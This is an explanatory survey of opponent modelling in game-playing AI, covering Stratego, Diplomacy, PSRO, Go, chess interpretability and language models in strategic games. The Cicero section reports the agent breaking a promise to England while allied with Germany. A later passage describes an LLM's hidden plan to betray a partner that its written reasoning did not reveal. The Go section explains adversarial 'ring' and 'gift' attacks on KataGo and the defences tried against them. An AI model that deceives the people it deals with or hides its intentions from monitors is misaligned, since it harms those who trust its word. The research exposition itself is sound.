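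Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, restores search by sampling likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from a belief network trained on self-play games. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, using its own move network for both sides, and averages the network's value estimates for the positions it reaches. It then shifts its move probabilities towards candidates with higher averages, with penalties that keep the new probabilities close to the network's original ones, and samples a move.

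Ataraxos, too, uses itself as the model of its opponent, both to predict future moves and to infer hidden pieces. When the opponent advances a piece, Ataraxos infers the piece's identity from which pieces it would itself have advanced in that position.

Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

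Sokota and colleagues also measured the playing strength of several versions:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Full search, with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 |
| Full search, without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 |

The full search rated 123 points above the bare network, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against it under the usual Elo formula. Without the penalty, the program played much worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to the peculiarities of the move network, choosing moves that work against the simulated replies but fail against other opponents. The penalty therefore also protects the program from errors in its opponent model.

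A program that uses itself as the model for other players predicts them more accurately when they really are copies of it. Sokota and colleagues built teams of Ataraxos agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The average score rose with each additional player that used search.

However, strong play under hidden information doesn't always need search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy for a real-time strategy game, trained by ordinary self-play with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

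### Cicero and the habits of human players

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. Different groups can settle on different conventions about whom to trust and when to attack, so a program that assumes everyone plays as it does may do well against copies of itself but badly against people.

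Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, started from a network trained to imitate people. Given the board and the messages so far, the network assigned a probability to each set of orders a player might give. Imitation alone was easy to manipulate because people who mention an agreement usually have one. A player could change the network's prediction of Cicero's own move just by claiming that Cicero had agreed to withdraw.

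Cicero therefore combined imitation with planning. It predicted that a player would choose orders with probability proportional to

t(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the value of the orders to that player, given what the others are likely to do, and λ sets how strongly the prediction sticks to human habits. Suppose people in an ally's position support their partner 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that supporting is worth 0.3 and attacking 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e³ = 18.1 for support and 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8 for attack, so Cicero would predict an attack with a probability of 45%. With λ = 0.5 the figure is 14%, and with λ = 0.02 it is above 99.9%.

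Each player's Q depends on the others' probabilities, so Cicero repeated the calculation for all seven players, adjusting each player's policy to the others'. It then chose its own orders in response to these predictions, giving human habits less weight than it had when making them. Ataraxos's update has a similar form but uses its own network in place of the policy that imitates people.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average, and it finished in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. A later Meta program, Diplodocus, played Diplomacy without messages and treated each player's λ as unknown, which allowed for opponents who calculated more or less carefully. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, its two versions had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

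Cicero's honesty is disputed. The developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They based its messages on the orders it was planning, so a message could accurately describe its plan when sent but be wrong a few minutes later, after new messages had changed the plan.

Peter Park and colleagues argued in a 2023 survey of AI deception that a change of plan doesn't explain everything Cicero did. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then contradicted that agreement by promising England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise.

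Cicero's design suggests how this could happen without a plan to deceive. Its messages were tied to its planned orders, but this put little constraint on a conditional offer such as "I'll defend you if someone attacks", because the offer isn't an order. The developers acknowledged that Cicero modeled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, not its effect on relationships later in the game. Its calculation therefore did not account for the loss of England's trust. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through tactics and had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

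### Training against a pool of policies

Another way to prepare for unfamiliar opponents is to train against many of them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents that learn together can overfit to each other, so they do worse with partners or rivals from outside their own training. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds up a pool of policies for each player by repeating three steps:

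1. Play the policies in the pools against each other and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in its pool.
3. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the other players' mixtures, and add it to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both pools start with only a policy that always plays rock, the best response is paper, so paper joins the pools. The equilibrium of the table is then to play paper, so scissors joins next. The table now covers the whole game, and its equilibrium is to play each policy with probability one third.

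Step 3 implicitly models the opponent as picking a policy from the pool before the game and sticking to it. Several older methods are special cases that use different mixtures. For example, putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives a version of fictitious play with whole policies in place of single moves.

Like gradient learning, PSRO can preserve the empty threat in the entry game, for example if the pools contain only an entrant that stays out and an incumbent that fights. Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the pool a minimum weight because responses to equilibrium mixtures don't generalise to parts of a game that those mixtures never reach. If the pool also contains an entrant that enters half the time, and this policy keeps a weight of 5%, the incumbent faces entry in 2.5% of games, so its best response has to share when entry occurs.

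*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) adds search to PSRO, both when training new policies and during play. Before each simulation, a network predicts the hidden facts, such as what the other player wants. The program then uses Bayes' rule to work out which policies in the pool best fit the opponent's moves so far, samples one, and uses it to simulate the opponent's replies. Unlike AlphaZero and Ataraxos, the program revises its opponent model during the game.

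They tested the method in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a set of books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 for the whole set, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns. Against a fixed opponent that had learned through self-play, the search method scored higher than an ordinary learner did after 20,000 training games.

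The results with people were less clear. Li and colleagues had 129 people play 547 games for money against five agents, none of which had trained on human data. Four combined PSRO with search, and the fifth was an ordinary self-play learner:

| Agent | Person's average | Agent's average | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
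| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93. The fair agent came close, but its search favored a high product of both players' rewards, so its success may be due as much to that goal as to its opponent model. Both competitive agents earned less than the ordinary learner, although they could plan and update their beliefs about the opponent. One possible reason is that Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the policies in the pool, and people may not resemble any of them.

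### Go positions that self-play rarely produces

An opponent can also exploit a program that models every opponent as a copy of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave the adversary a nearly accurate model of its opponent, whereas KataGo's search modeled the adversary as another copy of KataGo.

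The adversary plays poorly by normal standards, but it leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, while KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late. The adversary won 97% of games against a KataGo network that ran 4,096 simulations, or visits, per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. The attack could succeed even at ten million visits. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use it without a computer, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs that are vulnerable.

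KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later defence experiments. Self-play covers ordinary fights between groups of stones reasonably well but rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings well enough. This is another example of the off-path problem, since nothing in self-play pushes the two copies of KataGo towards such positions. More search doesn't necessarily help, because the same network selects which replies to examine and evaluates the resulting positions.

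Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. One was already in use. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers had started a small share of self-play games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how the attacks fared, with two of the figures coming from the project's web pages, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*:

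| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, ring positions in training | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, ring positions in training | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
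| After nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

Both defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. But the newly trained adversary still found a ring attack that worked at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

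The nine rounds resemble PSRO, since each side learns a response to opponents from earlier rounds. Wu's comment suggests why they were not enough. Rings vary in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how close each group is to capture, so there are a huge number of combinations. An adversary needs only one that works and gains little from finding others, so each round exposes the defender to only a small share of the combinations.

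Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to Wu, the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does. Similar shapes are harmless in most games, and the network seems to have overgeneralised from them. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring weakness.

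For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Ring attacks beat that program too, so convolution can't be the whole explanation for the vulnerability. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a network that alternates between the two designs. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, it reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the test didn't include an adversary trained against the new network, and KataGo's earlier defences had also looked good until researchers trained adversaries against them. The Go networks in this test also learned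 from human games instead of self-play, so the result may not carry over to programs trained like KataGo.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Those improvements are in ordinary games, where KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it.

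## Evidence from inside trained networks

A policy network that plays without search turns a position into move probabilities in a single pass. It may have learned only which moves tend to work in similar positions, or its layers may work out some of the coming moves before the last layer produces an answer. Because both can lead to the same move, researchers try to tell them apart by examining the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Much of this work is on chess, where the best line of play is often known.

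### A chess network's next move but one

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. The network is still strong without search, and a bot using a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square. It learned to imitate the results of searches run by an earlier version, without being shown the steps of those searches.

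Jenner and colleagues count each side's move separately, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second to the opponent. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with the rook on h4. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that the third move would be predictable in principle.

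Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one pawn removed, where the winning move no longer works. They then reran the original puzzle, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the winning move less likely, the network was using something stored on that square.

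In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take the probability from 50% to 37%. This comparison left out the first move's target square and the square where the two boards differed.

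Jenner and colleagues also found a likely route for information from the third move back to the first. Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, here the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Zeroing this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. When they blocked the heads for the third move's piece type from reading that move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

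Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts something from a network's activations without changing the network. It predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. A probe alone can't establish that the network uses the information, but here the patching results point to the same square. Both results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced, so they are weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

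### The opponent's reply

The evidence is weaker for the opponent's reply, the move in between. Patching the squares of that reply had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. One possible reason is that the replies in their puzzles are obvious, since the puzzles were limited to those where even the small network gave the reply a high probability.

The effect may also be small because patching can detect a reply only if removing it from the calculation makes the player's first move look worse. In the example, if patching erased the pawn's capture, White's knight would be safe on g6, and moving it there would look as good as before. Erasing the rook's checkmate would make the move look worse, because White would have lost a knight for nothing. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the network leaves the reply out of its calculation.

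In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, so patching cannot separate the effects of the two moves. In the remaining puzzles, where the squares differ, the reply's square wasn't especially important, and most of the other effects were weaker.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, got a different result with probes, which decoded the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy. Patching again showed no significant direct role for the squares of those moves. The opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than the player's own fifth. The probes' accuracy on the second move may come partly from the board itself, because probes on a random network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones. For the player's own moves,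 Cruz found effects up to the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit.

Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines of play, using puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Only about 600 of four million puzzles passed all the filters. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the two plans against each other. The effects were modest, and the groups of puzzles Cruz analysed contained 36 to 111 positions each.

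A newer Leela network provides more direct evidence about the opponent's options. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its activations down into features, patterns that often respond to something a chess player would recognise. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate on h7 because Black's knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending that square. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability the network gave the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

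This avoids the problem with patching the reply, because adding a defence should make the attack look worse. It shows that the network's choice in this position depends on what the opponent could do next. But the feature only marks where a rook can capture on the current board, so it is much simpler than a forecast of replies several moves ahead.

Leela's input also includes only the board, not who is playing, so whatever it computes about a reply is the same for every opponent, as in AlphaZero's search. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of planning in a network that solves the one-player puzzle game Sokoban, adds that the chess research has identified particular mechanisms but not the whole algorithm.

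### Plans that the network finds but doesn't play

In a position that Lin and colleagues studied, the network's first choice was a pawn capture, although a queen move would have won at once. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives the move that the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The network could follow these winning lines, since it gave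 each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

An early layer might pick the winning move by luck, for example because it favours captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these "forgotten" puzzles. Patching again picked out the third move's target square, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In some forgotten puzzles, patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the single connection from the third move to the first removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. At least in those cases, look-ahead helped produce the right answer before the last layer replaced it.

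The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces a forcing solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's preferred moves using measures from the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety. The late layers increasingly favour safety over attack.

To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers steered the network's choices by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. Steering it one layer before the end to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting let the network solve 519 more, but it failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

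The steering result supports the explanation, but it probably overstates how many plans the network had already found but not played. The same setting solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices are the right answer far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a network that attacks more will score better on puzzles whether or not it had already found the winning line.

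Removing the cautious layers wouldn't be a good remedy either. In a tournament between versions of the network that used the output of different layers, the full network had an Elo rating of 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier had 1670. The last layer improves most decisions but makes some unusual ones worse.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training method itself favours the wrong moves. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Training would therefore have corrected the network if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. This resembles the off-path problem in the entry game, where the incumbent keeps a bad response because nobody enters. The network seems to have learned the right calculation and a habit that is useful in common positions, but not which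 to follow when they conflict in a rare one.

An observer who read the winning line from the activations would predict the wrong move, and one who saw only the quiet move might conclude that the network had missed the win. An agent might likewise represent a rival's next move correctly but choose its own move as if it lacked that information. Explicit search helps Leela choose the winning move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that evaluates positions rates the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen one. With enough search, the full program solves these puzzles.

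### Noughts and crosses

Leela's results may not carry over to language models, which have to read a description of the game and can write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to play noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so they could use backward induction to calculate the best moves in each one. Training raised the accuracy of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 8% to about 76%.

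Nagar and Tan then used probes to find out what training had changed inside the network. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even before training, the probes could detect perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They did much worse on the strategic situation, a label that covers whether the player can force a win or must block a threat, which depends on the opponent's possible replies. The AUC for this label was 0.686 before training and 0.684 after.

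The model had therefore become much better at choosing moves, but its representation of the strategic situation was no clearer at the point where the researchers measured it. The model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when they replaced the verbal description of the board with a drawing made of text characters. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model had learned to use cues in the prompt better.

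But they probed the model at the end of the prompt, before it wrote its reasoning. If the model computed the opponent's replies while writing, the probes would have missed this. The probes also covered only 11 of the model's 28 layers. A low probe score shows only that one kind of probe didn't detect the information in one place, so it is weaker evidence than a high score.

They also patched activations between 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. With layer 25 patched, the model played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching layers 13, 17 or 21 made no difference. This locates the decision late in the network but doesn't show how the model reached it. The activations came from the point where the model gives its answer,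 so patching them may only transplant a finished choice. Jenner and colleagues' test is more informative about planning because it altered a square that the first move didn't use.

The written reasoning does contain look-ahead, but some of it describes an impossible game. In one example, the board is:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | O | O | X |
| Middle | X | X | – |
| Bottom | – | O | X |

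It is O's turn. The model wrote that O could force a win by taking the empty square in the middle row, because X would then have to block in the centre. But X already occupies the centre. O is in a losing position, because X can complete a line on either empty square and O can block only one. Nagar and Tan note that the model's move was optimal, but either legal move would have counted as optimal, since both lose equally quickly.

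In another position, the model described two Os and one empty square when the board had one O and six empty squares, but again chose an optimal move. These examples show that neither a plan in the right form nor a correct move proves that the model worked through the opponent's replies, though two examples are too few to show how common such errors are.

### What networks represent about other agents

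In cooperative tasks, unlike in chess or noughts and crosses, the best action often depends on what a particular partner will do. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. A linear probe on one agent's first hidden layer predicted with 50–70% accuracy which landmark another agent would end up at, against 33% by chance. It did better than a probe on the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract linearly. This could be a simple representation of intentions, but a layer that only compared distances to the landmarks might give a similar result.

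The experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. With the standard training method, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful games, so a probe could predict its destination without any information about the current game. Matiisen and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the agents' roles during training. They also paired agents from the standard method with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The agent with the strong preference had learned a division of labour with its training partners, so it completed the task in 78% of games when its usual landmark was free, but in at most 5% when it wasn't.

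Later work found that agents store more about their partners when the information is useful. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a memory to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Its partners were each fast or slow at preparing soup and fast or slow at serving it. The network received rewards only for soup, but it could decide which task its partner worked on. Probes on its memory couldn't identify the partner's speeds at the start of a game, but their accuracy rose as the game went on. When a partner switched halfway through from being fast at preparing to being fast at serving, the network changed the partner's task and production recovered.

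A network that couldn't assign tasks stored much less about its partners, even less than one trained with a single partner. This fits the idea that reward alone can produce an opponent model when the model helps an agent decide. Another possible explanation is that a network that assigns fast preparers to preparation keeps a record of its own assignments, and a probe infers the partner's speed from that record. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could overwrite the apparent representation of speed and see whether the network reassigns the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues used probes but didn't run this kind of causal test. The representations they found are of a partner's abilities, which can help predict its moves but are not its plan.

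*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has an Overcooked agent predict the next state of the kitchen, then infers the partner's next action from that prediction. This gets closer to a plan but covers only one step. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving networks for their own plans and for predictions about surrounding vehicles.

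Other designers build in the representation by giving the network an additional training goal, commonly predicting the opponent's next action. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the network to predict the agent's own future rewards, which gives more informative representations in some environments. An agent may need to know only the parts of a rival's behavior that affect its own rewards.

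Researchers have begun to use the same methods on language models in strategic games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes to look for opponents' strategies, private cards and hidden roles, and attributes poor play to broken links between what models observe, believe and do. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) looks for a model's plan to betray another player after promising to cooperate. The model's activations differed depending on whether it intended to keep the promise, but a classifier using the text of its private reasoning did no better than chance. The researchers recorded these activations while the model was declaring its action, so the activations may reflect the choice it was stating rather than a plan it had held since making the promise.

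Causal tests are also harder when another agent can respond. If researchers change one move, the other player sees a different history and may act differently for the rest of the game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore removes a representation from the model's activations and lets the agents continue the game from the altered moves, rather than measuring only its effect on a single choice.

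## Language models against opponents with known rules

A language model may lose a game because it predicted its opponent badly, because it predicted well but chose the wrong response, or because it did both correctly and was unlucky. The final score doesn't show which happened, and the model's written reasoning may not either. Researchers can separate these cases by having the model play a program whose rule they know. They can then compare the model's forecast with the program's actual probability of making each move, check whether the model's move was a best response to its forecast, and count its winnings separately.

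### Hide-and-seek

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Each match lasts 50 rounds, and the researchers ran 20 matches for each combination of model, role and opponent. A player that flips a coin averages 0 against any opponent, so an average well below 0 means the opponent is exploiting a pattern in the player's choices.

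Three of the opponents were k-ToM learners of known depth. The deepest, ToM2, models an opponent that is itself learning. The others followed simpler rules, such as win-stay/lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The language models received all the earlier moves and payoffs, but the prompt didn't identify the opponent.

Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, scored 48 out of 50 in every match against win-stay/lose-shift in one of the two roles. Against ToM2 it averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, winning 37% and 34% of rounds. The 3-billion-parameter version lost by less, and raising the reasoning effort of other models did not consistently improve their results. Win-stay/lose-shift reacts only to the last round, so a model can beat it by detecting a simple pattern. ToM2 is harder to beat because it adapts to patterns in the model's choices.

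Xie and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on recorded games, using the best reply to the opponent's actual move as the correct answer. Its average score per match against ToM2 rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. But choosing moves by coin flip would have averaged 0, so the model could have made most of this gain by becoming harder to predict, without predicting ToM2 any better. Against GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, the trained model averaged 1.9 points as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

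To test prediction directly, the researchers showed models the earlier rounds of recorded matches and asked for the probability that the opponent would choose 1 next. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the program's real probability. If that probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.04. The baseline is the error from always answering 0.5, which takes no skill.

A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the opponent chooses 1 with probability 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.95 makes the right choice with a squared error of 0.16, while one that forecasts 0.45 makes the wrong choice with a squared error of 0.01. A model can therefore learn to play better while its forecasts stay poor. On six short matches, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to play better had an average error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always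 answering 0.5.

Training on the probabilities themselves worked well as long as the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with a baseline of 0.059. But when the researchers removed the description in a new set of matches, the trained model's error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained the model further, leaving the description out of half the examples. This reduced the error on prompts without the description by about a third, but forecasts of the simplest learner, ToM0, got worse.

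A model this small may just be too weak to infer what kind of opponent it faces, so Xie and colleagues ran related tests on GPT-5.4 at a medium level of reasoning effort. Here "belief" means the program's own estimate of what the player facing it will do:

| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Result |
|---|---|
| The program's exact rules, applied round by round | Correct probability, to within 0.001, in 52 of 54 decisions |
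| Only the earlier moves and payoffs | Error of 0.027 in estimating the program's belief, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5 |
| The earlier moves and payoffs, plus the program's actual belief | Best action in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it used its own estimate |

In the last row, the figure rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. The model's forecast error also fell, from 0.043 to 0.015. The model made much worse choices when given beliefs from other matches, so it was using the content of the belief and not just reacting to an extra number in the prompt.

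GPT-5.4 could therefore carry out the program's calculation and act on the result, but it couldn't reliably infer that result from the moves. The moves did contain useful information, because a predictor trained for this task had a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The predictor had the advantage of training on other matches, however. Asking GPT-5.4 to state the program's belief before forecasting its move made no reliable difference.

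Acting on a supplied belief takes only one step. If a hider expects the seeker to choose 1, it will probably choose 0, so the seeker should choose 0 too. The 54 decisions also came from only six recorded matches, in which the opponent couldn't adapt to the model's better choices. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, and they may be better at inferring beliefs.

### Predicting before acting

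Models sometimes forecast an opponent's move correctly but don't use the forecast. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports this for GPT-4, a model from 2023, in Battle of the Sexes. Suppose a player earns 3 if both players choose its favourite option, 2 if both choose its partner's favourite, and 0 if they choose differently. If the partner alternates between the two options, the player averages 1.5 per round by always choosing its own favourite and 2.5 by following the alternation.

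GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner's moves when asked, but it didn't adjust its own choices to match. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing. Predicting the next move is enough in this case because the partner alternates regardless of what the player does. Kang later tested this method, called social chain-of-thought, on Qwen 3.5-27B.

Xie and colleagues tried a more elaborate version, in which the model had to name the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best response before making a final choice. Against ToM2, this raised GPT-5.4's average score per match by 9.0 points as hider and 1.7 points as seeker, though the seeker gain could be chance. These live matches used GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, so the prompt may have helped partly by letting the model reason before it chose.

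For Qwen2.5-32B, a similar prompt lowered the average score against win-stay/lose-shift by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The prompt's effect is harder to isolate here because the two sets of matches also differed in wording and other settings. Such a prompt could lower scores because a model that writes down a wrong forecast or a wrong response may then follow it.

In another of the experiments, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had just named as best. It named the correct response to its own forecast in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 as seeker. Even with a perfect forecast, the seeker would have chosen the wrong move more often than not.

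Reinforcement learning can make a model act consistently with its forecasts without making the forecasts accurate. In one run, Xie and colleagues rewarded the model both for accurate probabilities and for acting consistently with them. Its answers became more than 99% consistent at each step from forecast to final choice, but its forecasts had an error of 0.117, worse than the 0.078 it would have had by always answering 0.5.

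### Finding out what a target knows and wants

Players in hide-and-seek can only observe their opponents' moves, whereas players in a conversation can also ask questions. But they have to recognise what they need to know and get the answers before they act. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with a persuasion game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

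A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust and the speed of development, and the target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target lacks information about four. The target switches to the persuader's favourite proposal if it learns two particular facts, but prefers a different one if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to choose what to reveal based on what the target already knows and wants.

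In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, sorted the persuader's messages into questions and disclosures, and fixed rules determined the program's choice. In some games the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge, and in others it had to ask about them. Later experiments replaced the program with people, who first played with assigned values and then with their own.

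The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's favourite:

| Target | Values and knowledge | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
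| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

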